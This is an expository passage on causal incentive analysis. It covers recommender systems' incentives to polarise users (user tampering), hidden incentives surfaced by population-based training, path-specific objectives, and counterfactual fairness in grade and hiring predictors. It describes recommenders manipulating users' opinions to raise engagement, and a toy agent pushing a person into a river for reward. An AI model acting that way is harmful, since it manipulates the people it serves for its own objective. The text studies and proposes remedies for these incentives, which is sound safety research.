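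This independence is the same in every row of the table, yet the incentive appears once p exceeds 0.5. Opinion affects clicks only when the recommender shows political posts, and the recommender chooses which posts to show. Such an independence removes the incentive only if some optimal policy stays in the context where the independence holds. To check this, an analyst has to compare the value of staying in that context with the value of leaving it, which requires knowing p and the click rates for political posts.

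Political posts can have only a small advantage over apolitical ones even when the incentive looks large. At p = 0.51, political posts get only 0.006 more clicks, but the nested counterfactual differs from the actual clicks by 0.306, which measures how much the chosen policy relies on the changed opinion. Because the recommender gains only 0.006 by choosing that policy, a small change could make it go back to apolitical posts.

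### Changes that bring the incentive back

The threshold depends on every click rate in the model. If users tired of apolitical posts and clicked on only 48% of them, political posts would be the better choice for any p above 0.3.

Better information about users can also create a control incentive. Suppose political posts polarise half of all users with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.7. If the recommender cannot tell the two groups apart, the average probability is 0.4 and political posts would average 0.54 clicks, compared with 0.6 for apolitical posts, so it shows everyone apolitical posts. If it can observe which users are more susceptible, political posts average 0.72 clicks from that group, so it shows them political posts and has a control incentive on their opinions. Average clicks across all users rise from 0.6 to 0.66, and 35% of all users become polarised.

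A longer time horizon has a similar effect. Suppose each session of political posts polarises a moderate user with probability p = 0.3, and a polarised user stays polarised. The recommender fixes its plan in advance. After t political sessions, a user who started out moderate is polarised with probability $1 - 0.7^t$. The table shows clicks per post, summed over all sessions.

| Sessions | Political posts throughout | Apolitical posts throughout | Control incentive on opinion |
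|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.6 | Absent |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.2 | Absent |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.8 | Absent |
| 4 | 2.54 | 2.4 | Present |

No plan that mixes the two kinds of post beats the better of these two plans. With four sessions, later gains make up for the early losses on political posts, because by the last session the user is more likely than not to be polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this kind of strategy "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement.

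The incentive also appears if the independence is only approximate. Suppose polarised users click on apolitical posts at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.6. With one session and p = 0.3, apolitical posts are still optimal. But if the user had the opinion that political posts would have produced, the expected click rate on apolitical posts would fall from 0.6 to 0.57, so the recommender has a control incentive on opinion. The incentive is to keep the user moderate, which the recommender does by showing apolitical posts, as it would have done without the incentive.

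### Rewarding predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues point out that designers can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, since posts will influence people, but they can change the objective. In their redesign, the recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. The influenced opinion then has no path to utility, so the recommender has no control incentive on it, whatever functions and probabilities the model uses.

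In the worked example, the user's original opinion is moderate, so the predicted click rate is 0.3 for political posts and 0.6 for apolitical posts, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.8, the redesigned recommender shows apolitical posts and gets 0.18 fewer actual clicks per post than it would by showing political ones. It can still tailor its choices to each user, because the predicted click rate for political posts is 0.9 when a user arrives already polarised.

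A comment on the post *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example that applies the redesign to a sequence of suggestions. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who does not click on one leaves. Users click on a suggested cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

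Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97, so a recommender rewarded for actual clicks shows pandas. The redesigned recommender is instead rewarded for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. These predictions give each panda post a 40% chance of a click and the five together a total of about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

The redesign works only if the predictions are about the original user. Everitt and colleagues warn against a predictor that includes the effect of earlier posts on opinion. Suppose engineers train the predictor on logs of political sessions at p = 0.8. Political posts in these logs average 0.78 clicks, and a predictor that reproduces this average makes them optimal again. The diagram of the redesign would still have no path through the influenced opinion, but the recommender would behave exactly as it did before the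 redesign.

To avoid this, Carey and colleagues suggest either assuming that the effects of different posts are independent or training the predictor on users who have each seen only one post. The commenter with the panda example objects that the assumption is false in practice and that the second approach leaves much less data to learn from. Recommenders also have to infer a user's original opinion from clicks, often by grouping similar users, which makes it hard to separate the user's opinions before a particular set of posts from those after it.

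### When another variable stands in for opinion

Armstrong and Gorman themselves object that removing one variable from the objective may achieve little if another variable carries the same information. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was why they lost, and buy it. To discourage the system from influencing players this way, the designers reward it for the purchases it would predict if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

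This works if the expensive weapon and the cheap one are both swords. Whichever opponent the system chooses, the player learns to use a sword, and with the original ranking the player would buy the cheaper one.

Now let the expensive weapon be a mace. With invented prices, the sword costs 5 and the mace costs 10. Losing to a mace changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to use a mace. In all the system's data, the two changes occur together:

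- Players who faced a sword have the original ranking and know about swords. They buy the sword for 5.
- Players who faced a mace have the changed ranking and know about maces. They buy the mace for 10.

The redesigned objective requires a prediction for players who know about maces but still have the original ranking, and the data contains no such players. A predictor that attributes purchases to rankings predicts 5 for them, while one that attributes purchases to knowledge predicts 10, and both fit the data equally well. With the second predictor, the system keeps matching new players against opponents with maces.

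More varied data may not resolve this. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the only players who learn about maces without changing their ranking are artists who buy the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of all players on a few unusual ones.

The graphical test correctly shows that the system has no control incentive on the ranking. It does flag the player's knowledge, which still has a path to predicted purchases. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. In a reply to the post, the researchers who proposed the redesign agreed that an agent may influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, and said this was why they had renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive.

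Carey's 2024 version of the redesign defines the target more carefully. It rewards the recommender for the clicks its posts would get from the same user after that user had instead viewed inert posts, which do not change preferences. Nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, because users respond with the opinions they actually have, and no experiment can measure the clicks without further assumptions. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues that gives one set of assumptions under which designers could infer the clicks from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour.

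### Incentives that a learner does not pursue

An optimal policy takes every opportunity to improve its objective, but a trained system may not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for this difference. In the paper, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed, though a learner may still fail to pursue it because of limited data or bad luck.

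With p = 0.3 and a single session, the recommender has no control incentive on opinion, hidden or otherwise. With four sessions it has one, but the incentive is hidden from a short-sighted learner, which adjusts its choice in each session using only that session's clicks. Such a learner compares 0.48 with 0.6 and shows apolitical posts.

This protection depends on the rest of the training process. If engineers trained many such recommenders and kept those with the most clicks over four sessions, they would tend to keep any that happened to show political posts throughout, because these would average 2.54 clicks instead of 2.4.

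Krueger and colleagues tested this possibility with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They used two very simple tasks in which a learner could sacrifice present performance for future performance, although its own training was based only on present performance.

In the first task, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is certain to be 0 at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, which is worthwhile in the long run if the other number's variance is greater than 0.25.

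The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, so a short-sighted learner should defect. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5.

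Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did what their designers intended in both tasks. With population-based training and large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance for future gains, even though neither the loss function nor the rewards had changed. Failures were more common when the replacement step was more frequent.

Some learners cooperated even when replacement followed every step, so selection over a longer period was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues think selection also favoured cooperation because successive moves were correlated, so that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move and earns a higher reward for it. In support of this, they found that Q-learning could fail even without a population. In three of five runs, a Q-learner trained only on immediate reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually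 repeated its last move, so it had little data on how defecting and cooperating compared after the same previous move.

They then simulated a news recommender, a small neural network that predicts which type of article a user will click on. The simulation was designed so that users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and more, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the platform. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training.

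As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the later benefits of a learner's actions go to its successor. This brought behaviour in the two simple tasks close to that of ordinary learners, with some exceptions in small populations, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

These small simulations had drift built in, so they don't indicate how much influence commercial recommenders have. They do show that rewarding a system only for immediate results may not keep an incentive hidden. A diagram with only the current session's clicks as utility would have no path through users' later opinions, but the training process as a whole could still select for changing those opinions.

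### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise the predicted-clicks redesign in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They divide the environment into ordinary and delicate variables. A variable is delicate if designers would struggle to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since even ranking them may be unethical.

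A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate variables. For the recommender, it gives posts d the value

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}],$$

the clicks that posts d would get if the user's opinion were the one that some default posts $\bar d$ would have produced. This is a nested counterfactual like the one that tests for a control incentive. Here it serves as the training objective. With apolitical posts as the default, political posts are worth 0.3 and apolitical posts 0.6 for every p.

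The default matters if opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose 60% of users would become polarised during the session even if they saw only apolitical posts. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate what the delicate variable would have been:

- Keep it at its initial value, as in the predicted-clicks redesign. Political posts are then worth 0.3, and the recommender shows apolitical posts.
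- Predict it from how such variables usually change.
- Simulate it under a default policy that the designers trust. If that policy shows apolitical posts, political posts are worth 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the recommender shows them.

None of these options gives the recommender a control incentive on opinion, as long as the estimate does not depend on the recommender's choice of posts. Keeping the initial value is the simplest option, but the recommender then chooses posts for opinions that many of its users no longer hold. Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice, though it requires a good simulation of the whole system. Experiments cannot generally identify these effects over more than one time step without further assumptions.

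An agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts illustrates the intended behaviour. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It does not move the person to clear its way, but it also does not act to keep them where they are.

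Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction for human preferences. They would often rather have a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences than one with an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change people's minds.

Farquhar and colleagues then applied their method to the news simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, since winning loyalty through good service is acceptable. Population-based training had revealed the incentive to change interests, so they changed it to score each recommender on its performance with the estimated interests instead of the interests its own articles had produced.

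Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating interests reduced the drift by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Simulating a default policy worked marginally better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy and led to more drift.

Drift continued under all of these methods. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it causes more drift, whether or not it has an incentive to.

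### Influence as a side effect

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. The worked example becomes an unstable case if political posts get 0.7 clicks from a moderate user instead of 0.3, with the other rates unchanged and p = 0.8.

| Reward | Political posts | Apolitical posts | Control incentive on opinion | Users polarised |
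|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.86 | 0.6 | Present | 80% |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 0.7 | 0.6 | Absent | 80% |

The redesign removes the incentive but doesn't change what users experience. Political posts are now the most popular choice with moderate users, so showing these users what they already like polarises them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar possible case, where the content that most interests a user, given their current views, also happens to radicalise them. The same problem arises if every available post changes opinions, since the recommender has to show something.

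Carey's impact incentive covers such cases, because it includes influence that is only a side effect as well as influence that helps the agent gain utility. Under both rewards in the table, the only optimal policy influences opinion, but that influence contributes to the score only under the first. A designer who wants to know whether users' opinions will change therefore needs to examine the optimal policy's effects as well as its control incentives. A control incentive also does not imply that opinions will change. The recommender whose polarised users clicked less on apolitical posts had a control incentive on opinion but left opinions unchanged.

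### A field experiment on X

Whether political opinions are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggested that they might be, because most people can think critically when they face influences from many directions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real users in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of the social media platform X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 participants completed the final survey.

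Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 41% of those who switched expressed a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who did not. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties.

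So the posts affected some opinions, while the experiment detected no effect on others. An analyst who represents all of these opinions with a single node in the causal diagram would miss this difference. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed did affect affective polarisation.

The experiment does not show that X's algorithm has a control incentive on its users' opinions. The algorithm increased both engagement and conservative views, but engagement might have risen just as much if nobody's views had changed. In the worked example, this would be like knowing that p is above zero but not how the click rates of moderate and polarised users differ. To test for the incentive, researchers would need to estimate how users would have responded to the same posts if their opinions had not changed.

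Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political attitudes. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram similarly found no detectable political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues' partial explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed.

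This persistence makes the predicted-clicks redesign harder to apply. About three-quarters of participants were already using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so a designer who treated their opinions at that point as the original ones would include the results of earlier influence in the baseline. The list of accounts a user follows could also act as a proxy for opinion, much like the player's knowledge of maces. If the recommender can change that list and the click predictor uses it, the objective may still reward posts that change opinions, even with the opinion held at its original value.

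## Whether a grade predictor responds to race

Response incentives concern what influences an agent's decision, while the examples of reward tampering and polarised users concern the decision's effects. Everitt and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

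### The diagram

In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction:

$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{predicted grade}$$

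The predictor observes the student's high school and gender but not their race, so the diagram also has information links from high school and gender to the predicted grade. Gender has no other arrows, because Everitt and colleagues assume it doesn't affect grades.

High school is a requisite observation because the path from it through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender is not requisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, which blocks that path. Removing the link from gender to the predicted grade gives the minimal reduction, which still contains the path race → high school → predicted grade. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

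Race has no value of information here, because it doesn't improve the grade prediction once the school is an input. The predictor can still have an incentive to respond to race indirectly, through the school.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such incentives are possible with a construction that, applied to this diagram, looks nothing like a real university. Every student has the same race, coded as 1. The school is race multiplied by a coin toss of −1 or 1, the grade equals the school, and utility is the grade multiplied by the prediction. The optimal predictor copies the school. Setting race to 0, a value that no student has, makes the school 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the predictor has no information about the toss and cannot always make the same prediction as before.

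### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if its probabilities would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}, a)$$

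for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of observations pa and attribute a that can occur. To compute the left side, one uses the student's observations and race to update the probabilities of the background variables, then sets race to a′ and works out the school and the prediction again. A predictor that gives the same grade to everyone from the same school can therefore be unfair, because a student of another race might have gone to a different school.

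Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, some of which are possible, such as changing the names on job applications. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can intervene on a person's race.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. In their earlier paper, Carey and colleagues state the equivalent result that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair exactly when there is no response incentive.

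A policy that never responds to race is fair, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. If it randomises, a student's prediction might still change with race even though the probability of each prediction does not. But one can replace it with a policy that takes the predictions the fair policy might make in each context and always picks the first in some fixed order. Changing a student's race does not change which predictions are possible, so the new policy never responds to race. It is also optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only among equally good predictions.

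The theorem distinguishes unfairness that is possible from unfairness that accuracy requires. Kusner and colleagues show that a prediction is fair if it depends only on variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect. The grade predictor sees gender, so it could be unfair with respect to gender, but accuracy does not require it to be.

Carey and colleagues mention the objection that the effect of an attribute such as race may be acceptable if it passes through a reasonable feature. A university might argue that the high school is such a feature. They leave a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work. They also describe a stricter test, which finds an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. This test would find no such incentive in the grade predictor, because race has no value of information once the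 school is known.

### Two schools and two loss functions

A specified model with invented numbers shows when the response incentive on race exists. Half the students belong to racial group 1 and half to group 2. In each group, 60% attended their nearest school, which is Northside for group 1 and Southside for group 2. The other 40% were assigned by lottery, half to each school, so 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 went to Northside. Students either pass or fail at university, and their chance of passing depends only on their school.

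The best prediction depends on the loss function. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, compare two:

- **Squared error.** The predictor gives a number d between 0 and 1 and loses the squared difference between d and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the chance of passing is q, the expected loss is $q(1-d)^2 + (1-q)d^2 = (d-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when d = q.
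- **Zero-one loss.** The predictor says pass or fail and loses 1 if it is wrong. Pass is the better prediction if q is above 0.5, and fail if q is below 0.5.

In the table, the figure or prediction for Northside comes first.

| Pass rates | Best predictions, squared error | Incentive on race | Best predictions, zero-one loss | Incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 | Absent | Pass and pass | Absent |
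| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.6 | Present | Pass and pass | Absent |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | Present | Pass and fail | Present |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 | Present | Pass and either | Absent |

If both pass rates are 0.7, the school makes no difference to the grade, so the predictor has no reason to use it.

If the chances of passing at the two schools are 0.8 and 0.6, the predictor responds to race under squared error. Consider a student from group 2 who went to Southside and whose predicted chance of passing is 0.6. The probability that this student went there because it was the nearest school, and not through the lottery, is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Had the student belonged to group 1, the prediction would therefore have been 0.8 with probability 75%. Under zero-one loss, the predictor predicts that everyone will pass, so race makes no difference.

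If the pass rates are 0.6 and 0.4, they fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and the incentive is present under both loss functions.

Under zero-one loss, the incentive depends on whether the schools' pass rates fall on opposite sides of 0.5, not on the size of the gap between them. Pass rates of 0.51 and 0.49 create the incentive, but 0.99 and 0.51 do not. The two losses can have opposite effects on the gap between the groups' average predictions, but that is a separate question from whether the incentive exists.

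Whether admissions respond to race also depends on how the university uses the predictions. Ashurst and colleagues note that thresholding a predicted probability at 0.5 gives the same result as zero-one loss. With pass rates of 0.8 and 0.6, a university that admitted everyone above 0.5 would admit applicants from both schools, so its admissions would not respond to race even though the predictions do. With a threshold of 0.7, it would admit only applicants from Northside.

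A causal diagram of real data can also contain an arrow that has almost no effect. Kusner and colleagues fitted a causal model to data on US law students, in which race and sex affect both entrance exam scores and earlier grades. Changing a student's race in this model changed the predictions of an ordinary predictor, but changing their sex hardly did. The fitted weights for earlier grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and those for exam scores were 1.1 for both.

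### Ties at 0.5

Suppose the pass rate is exactly 0.5 at Southside and 0.6 at Northside. Either prediction for Southside students is wrong half the time, so predicting that everyone will pass is optimal under zero-one loss. That prediction is also fair, so the response incentive is absent. But predicting that only Northside students will pass is equally optimal, and it is unfair with respect to race.

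An equally accurate predictor could predict a pass for women from Southside and a fail for men from Southside. This would be unfair with respect to gender, even though the graphical test rules out a response incentive on gender. The absence of an incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy is fair, and training might produce a different one. Penalising wrong predictions of a fail slightly more than wrong predictions of a pass would break the tie in favour of predicting a pass for everyone.

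Ties also show why the proof has to deal with randomised policies. If both pass rates are 0.5, the predictor could toss a coin for each student and predict a pass on heads for Northside students and on tails for Southside students. Changing a student's race can then reverse their prediction, so the policy responds to race. It is still counterfactually fair, because the chance of a predicted pass is always one half.

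Under squared error, each pass rate has only one best prediction, so if the incentive is absent, the only optimal policy is fair. However, a trained predictor may not be optimal. If the true pass rate is 0.7 for both racial groups but the rates in the training data happen to be 0.72 and 0.68, a predictor that fits the data will respond to race without an incentive to do so.

### A lottery for school places

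For the 40% of students who got their places by lottery, race has no effect on which school they attend. This context-specific independence does not remove the response incentive in the model above.

A response in one setting of the background variables counts, so one kind of student whose school depends on race is enough. The table shows results for different shares of places allocated by the lottery, with pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and zero-one loss.

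| Places allocated by lottery | Share of group 1 at Northside | Share of group 2 at Northside | Predicted fails that become passes if race changes | Incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | Present |
| 40% | 80% | 20% | 60% | Present |
| 90% | 55% | 45% | 10% | Present |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0% | Absent |

The fourth column is the positive switch rate, one of the measures that *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes. It shows how widespread the response to race is, which the incentive does not. At 90%, race affects few predictions, but every optimal predictor is still unfair to the students whose predictions it affects.

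A school's intake figures cannot prove that the incentive is absent. Suppose half the students in each group would attend Northside if they were in group 1 and Southside if they were in group 2, while the other half would do the reverse. Each school then takes half of each group, just as it would if all places were allocated by lottery, but every student's school depends on their race. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero may mean that half the people gain and half lose. An analyst therefore needs to know how students got their places.

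### Changing the loss or withholding the school

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor. Race then has no path to the prediction, so every predictor is fair with respect to race, even a badly trained one. The table compares this with changing the loss function, for pass rates of 0.8 and 0.6. For the squared error under zero-one loss, a predicted pass counts as 1.

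| Design | Mean squared error | Wrong predictions, after rounding to pass or fail | Incentive on race | Incentive if Southside's pass rate fell to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School visible, squared error | 0.20 | 30% | Present | Present |
| School visible, zero-one loss | 0.30 | 30% | Absent | Present |
| School withheld, squared error | 0.21 | 30% | Absent | Absent |

Without the school, the best prediction under squared error is 0.7 for everyone, which raises the error by only 0.01. Changing the loss function raises the error by 0.10, because the predictor no longer gives probabilities. This change also stops working if Southside's pass rate falls below 0.5.

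In this model, removing the incentive by changing the loss function gives no more accurate predictions than withholding the school. If zero-one loss removes the incentive, some optimal predictor makes the same predictions for both schools, so withholding the school does not reduce accuracy. A designer who has switched to zero-one loss can therefore also withhold the school, which keeps the incentive from returning if the pass rates change. When the pass rates are 0.6 and 0.4, zero-one loss does not remove the incentive, and withholding the school raises the share of wrong predictions from 40% to 50%.

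Neither remedy helps the university choose between applicants here, because everyone gets the same prediction. Withholding the school also gives race value of information under squared error. With pass rates of 0.8 and 0.6, 76% of group 1 and 64% of group 2 pass, so knowing a student's race would reduce the error by 0.0036. A real predictor would have other information, which might also depend on race. If the designers added postcodes that did, using them would reduce the predictor's error. The guarantee holds only if the diagram includes every such connection.

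Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, show how much the disadvantage of withholding inputs can vary. They estimated causal graphs from student data, then withheld the sensitive attribute and everything it affected.

- **Open University students, with disability as the sensitive attribute.** This meant withholding only disability and previous education. Scores on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect fell from 0.65–0.72 to 0.62–0.65, depending on the type of model.
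- **Mathematics students at two Portuguese schools, with gender as the sensitive attribute.** In the estimated graph, gender affected study time, which affected earlier grades, so Kim and Kim had to withhold those grades as well. The mean squared error rose from 2.8–5.3 to more than 17.

Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected every available feature of the law students, so they had no unaffected feature to predict from. They instead predicted grades from estimates of quantities that race and sex do not affect, such as a student's underlying knowledge. The root mean squared error rose from 0.873 with all features to 0.918 or 0.929, depending on the method. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but its predictions still changed with race.

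The lottery allows a less drastic remedy in the worked example. Designers could give the predictor a student's school only if the student got their place by lottery. Under squared error, it would predict 0.8 or 0.6 for these students and 0.7 for everyone else. The diagram would still have a path from race through school to the prediction, so the graphical test would flag race. But there would be no response incentive, because race affects the school only for students whose school is hidden from the predictor. The counterfactual oracle similarly has two arrows that are never active together.

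This design has a mean squared error of 0.206, and no fair predictor can do better in this model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that the best fair predictor averages the predictions a person would get with each value of the attribute, weighted by how common each value is. Under squared error, fairness raises the error by at least the variance of the attribute multiplied by the average squared effect of the attribute on a person's expected outcome. Here that is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.006. The result assumes that the attribute is independent of the background variables and that those variables can be worked out from the attribute and the observed features. Both assumptions hold here if race, school and lottery status are all known. But if one group were more likely to enter the lottery, whether the predictor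 saw a student's school would depend on race, and the incentive would return.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) corrects a trained predictor's outputs instead of withholding features. The method ranks each student's predicted grade among students of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across the groups. It needs a measure of ability that is independent of the sensitive attribute and can be recovered from the data. It also leaves some unfairness in any finite sample. The bound on this unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of students, so making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many students.

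## Group disparities in predictions under different loss functions

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would stay the same had the person's race or gender been different. Other fairness measures compare group averages, such as the average prediction for men and for women. A gap between these averages may match a gap in outcomes. If 60% of men and 50% of women pass a test, the average predictions for the two groups will also differ by 10 percentage points if they are accurate. Ashurst and colleagues ask when an optimal predictor shows a larger gap than its training labels, the recorded outcomes it learns from.

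They measure the gap in a variable by its average total variation (ATV), which is the variable's average in one group minus its average in the other. If Y is the label and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, the introduced total variation is

$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat{Y})| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|.$$

A positive introduced variation means that the predictions differ more between the groups than the labels do. Zero means that the two gaps are equal in size, and a negative value means that the gap in predictions is smaller. The direction of the gaps doesn't matter, so if the labels favoured men by 0.1 and the predictions favoured women by 0.1, the introduced variation would be zero.

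A perfectly accurate predictor introduces no variation, because its predictions equal the labels. When a predictor's inputs are too limited for perfect accuracy, the loss function determines which predictions are best. Everitt and colleagues suggest testing for an incentive towards any kind of unfairness by checking whether it is present under all optimal policies. Ashurst and colleagues apply this test to variation, so there is an incentive to introduce it if every optimal predictor does so.

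### The hiring test

In their first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is the applicant's degree, which is either maths or statistics. Gender affects the degree, and the degree affects the result:

$$\text{gender} \to \text{degree} \to \text{test result} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{prediction}$$

An information link also runs from the degree to the prediction. Among the men, 80% have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, while among the women the shares are reversed. The pass rate is 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates. The pass rates by gender are therefore

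- men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506
- women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

Under squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates. The average predictions are then 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women. This difference equals the label gap of 0.012, so the introduced variation is zero.

Under zero-one loss, the best predictor predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. It predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women. The prediction gap is 0.6 and the introduced variation is 0.588, although the diagram and the data are the same as before.

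This larger gap comes with only a small gain in accuracy. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the predictor is right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for predicting that everyone will pass. But zero-one loss counts only errors, so the more accurate predictor is optimal regardless of the gap.

The table varies the pass rates and keeps the shares of men and women with each degree fixed. Under squared error, the gap in predictions always equals the gap in labels here.

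| Pass rates, maths and statistics | Label gap | Prediction gap, zero-one loss | Introduced variation, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.012 | 0.6 | 0.588 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.588 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.51 and 0.505 | 0.003 | 0 | −0.003 |

Zero-one loss introduces the most variation when the degree barely predicts the result but the pass rates fall on either side of 0.5. When the degree almost determines the result, the labels already differ between groups about as much as the predictions do. If both pass rates are above 0.5, everyone gets the same prediction and the gap between groups in predictions disappears. Raising the statistics pass rate from 0.49 to 0.505 changes the introduced variation from 0.588 to slightly below zero.

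In the original example, the predictor responds to gender under both losses because gender affects which degree some applicants take, and the best predictions for the two degrees differ. The predictor therefore has a response incentive on gender, like the one on race in the grade predictor, even when squared error introduces no variation.

### A graphical test for any loss function

A diagram allows an incentive to introduce variation if and only if the sensitive attribute is d-connected to a requisite input without conditioning on any variables. The diagram for the hiring test meets this condition because gender affects the degree, which is a requisite input.

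The condition is necessary because some optimal predictor uses only requisite inputs. If none of these inputs is d-connected to gender, they are all independent of it. The average prediction is then the same for men and women, so the prediction gap is zero and cannot exceed the label gap.

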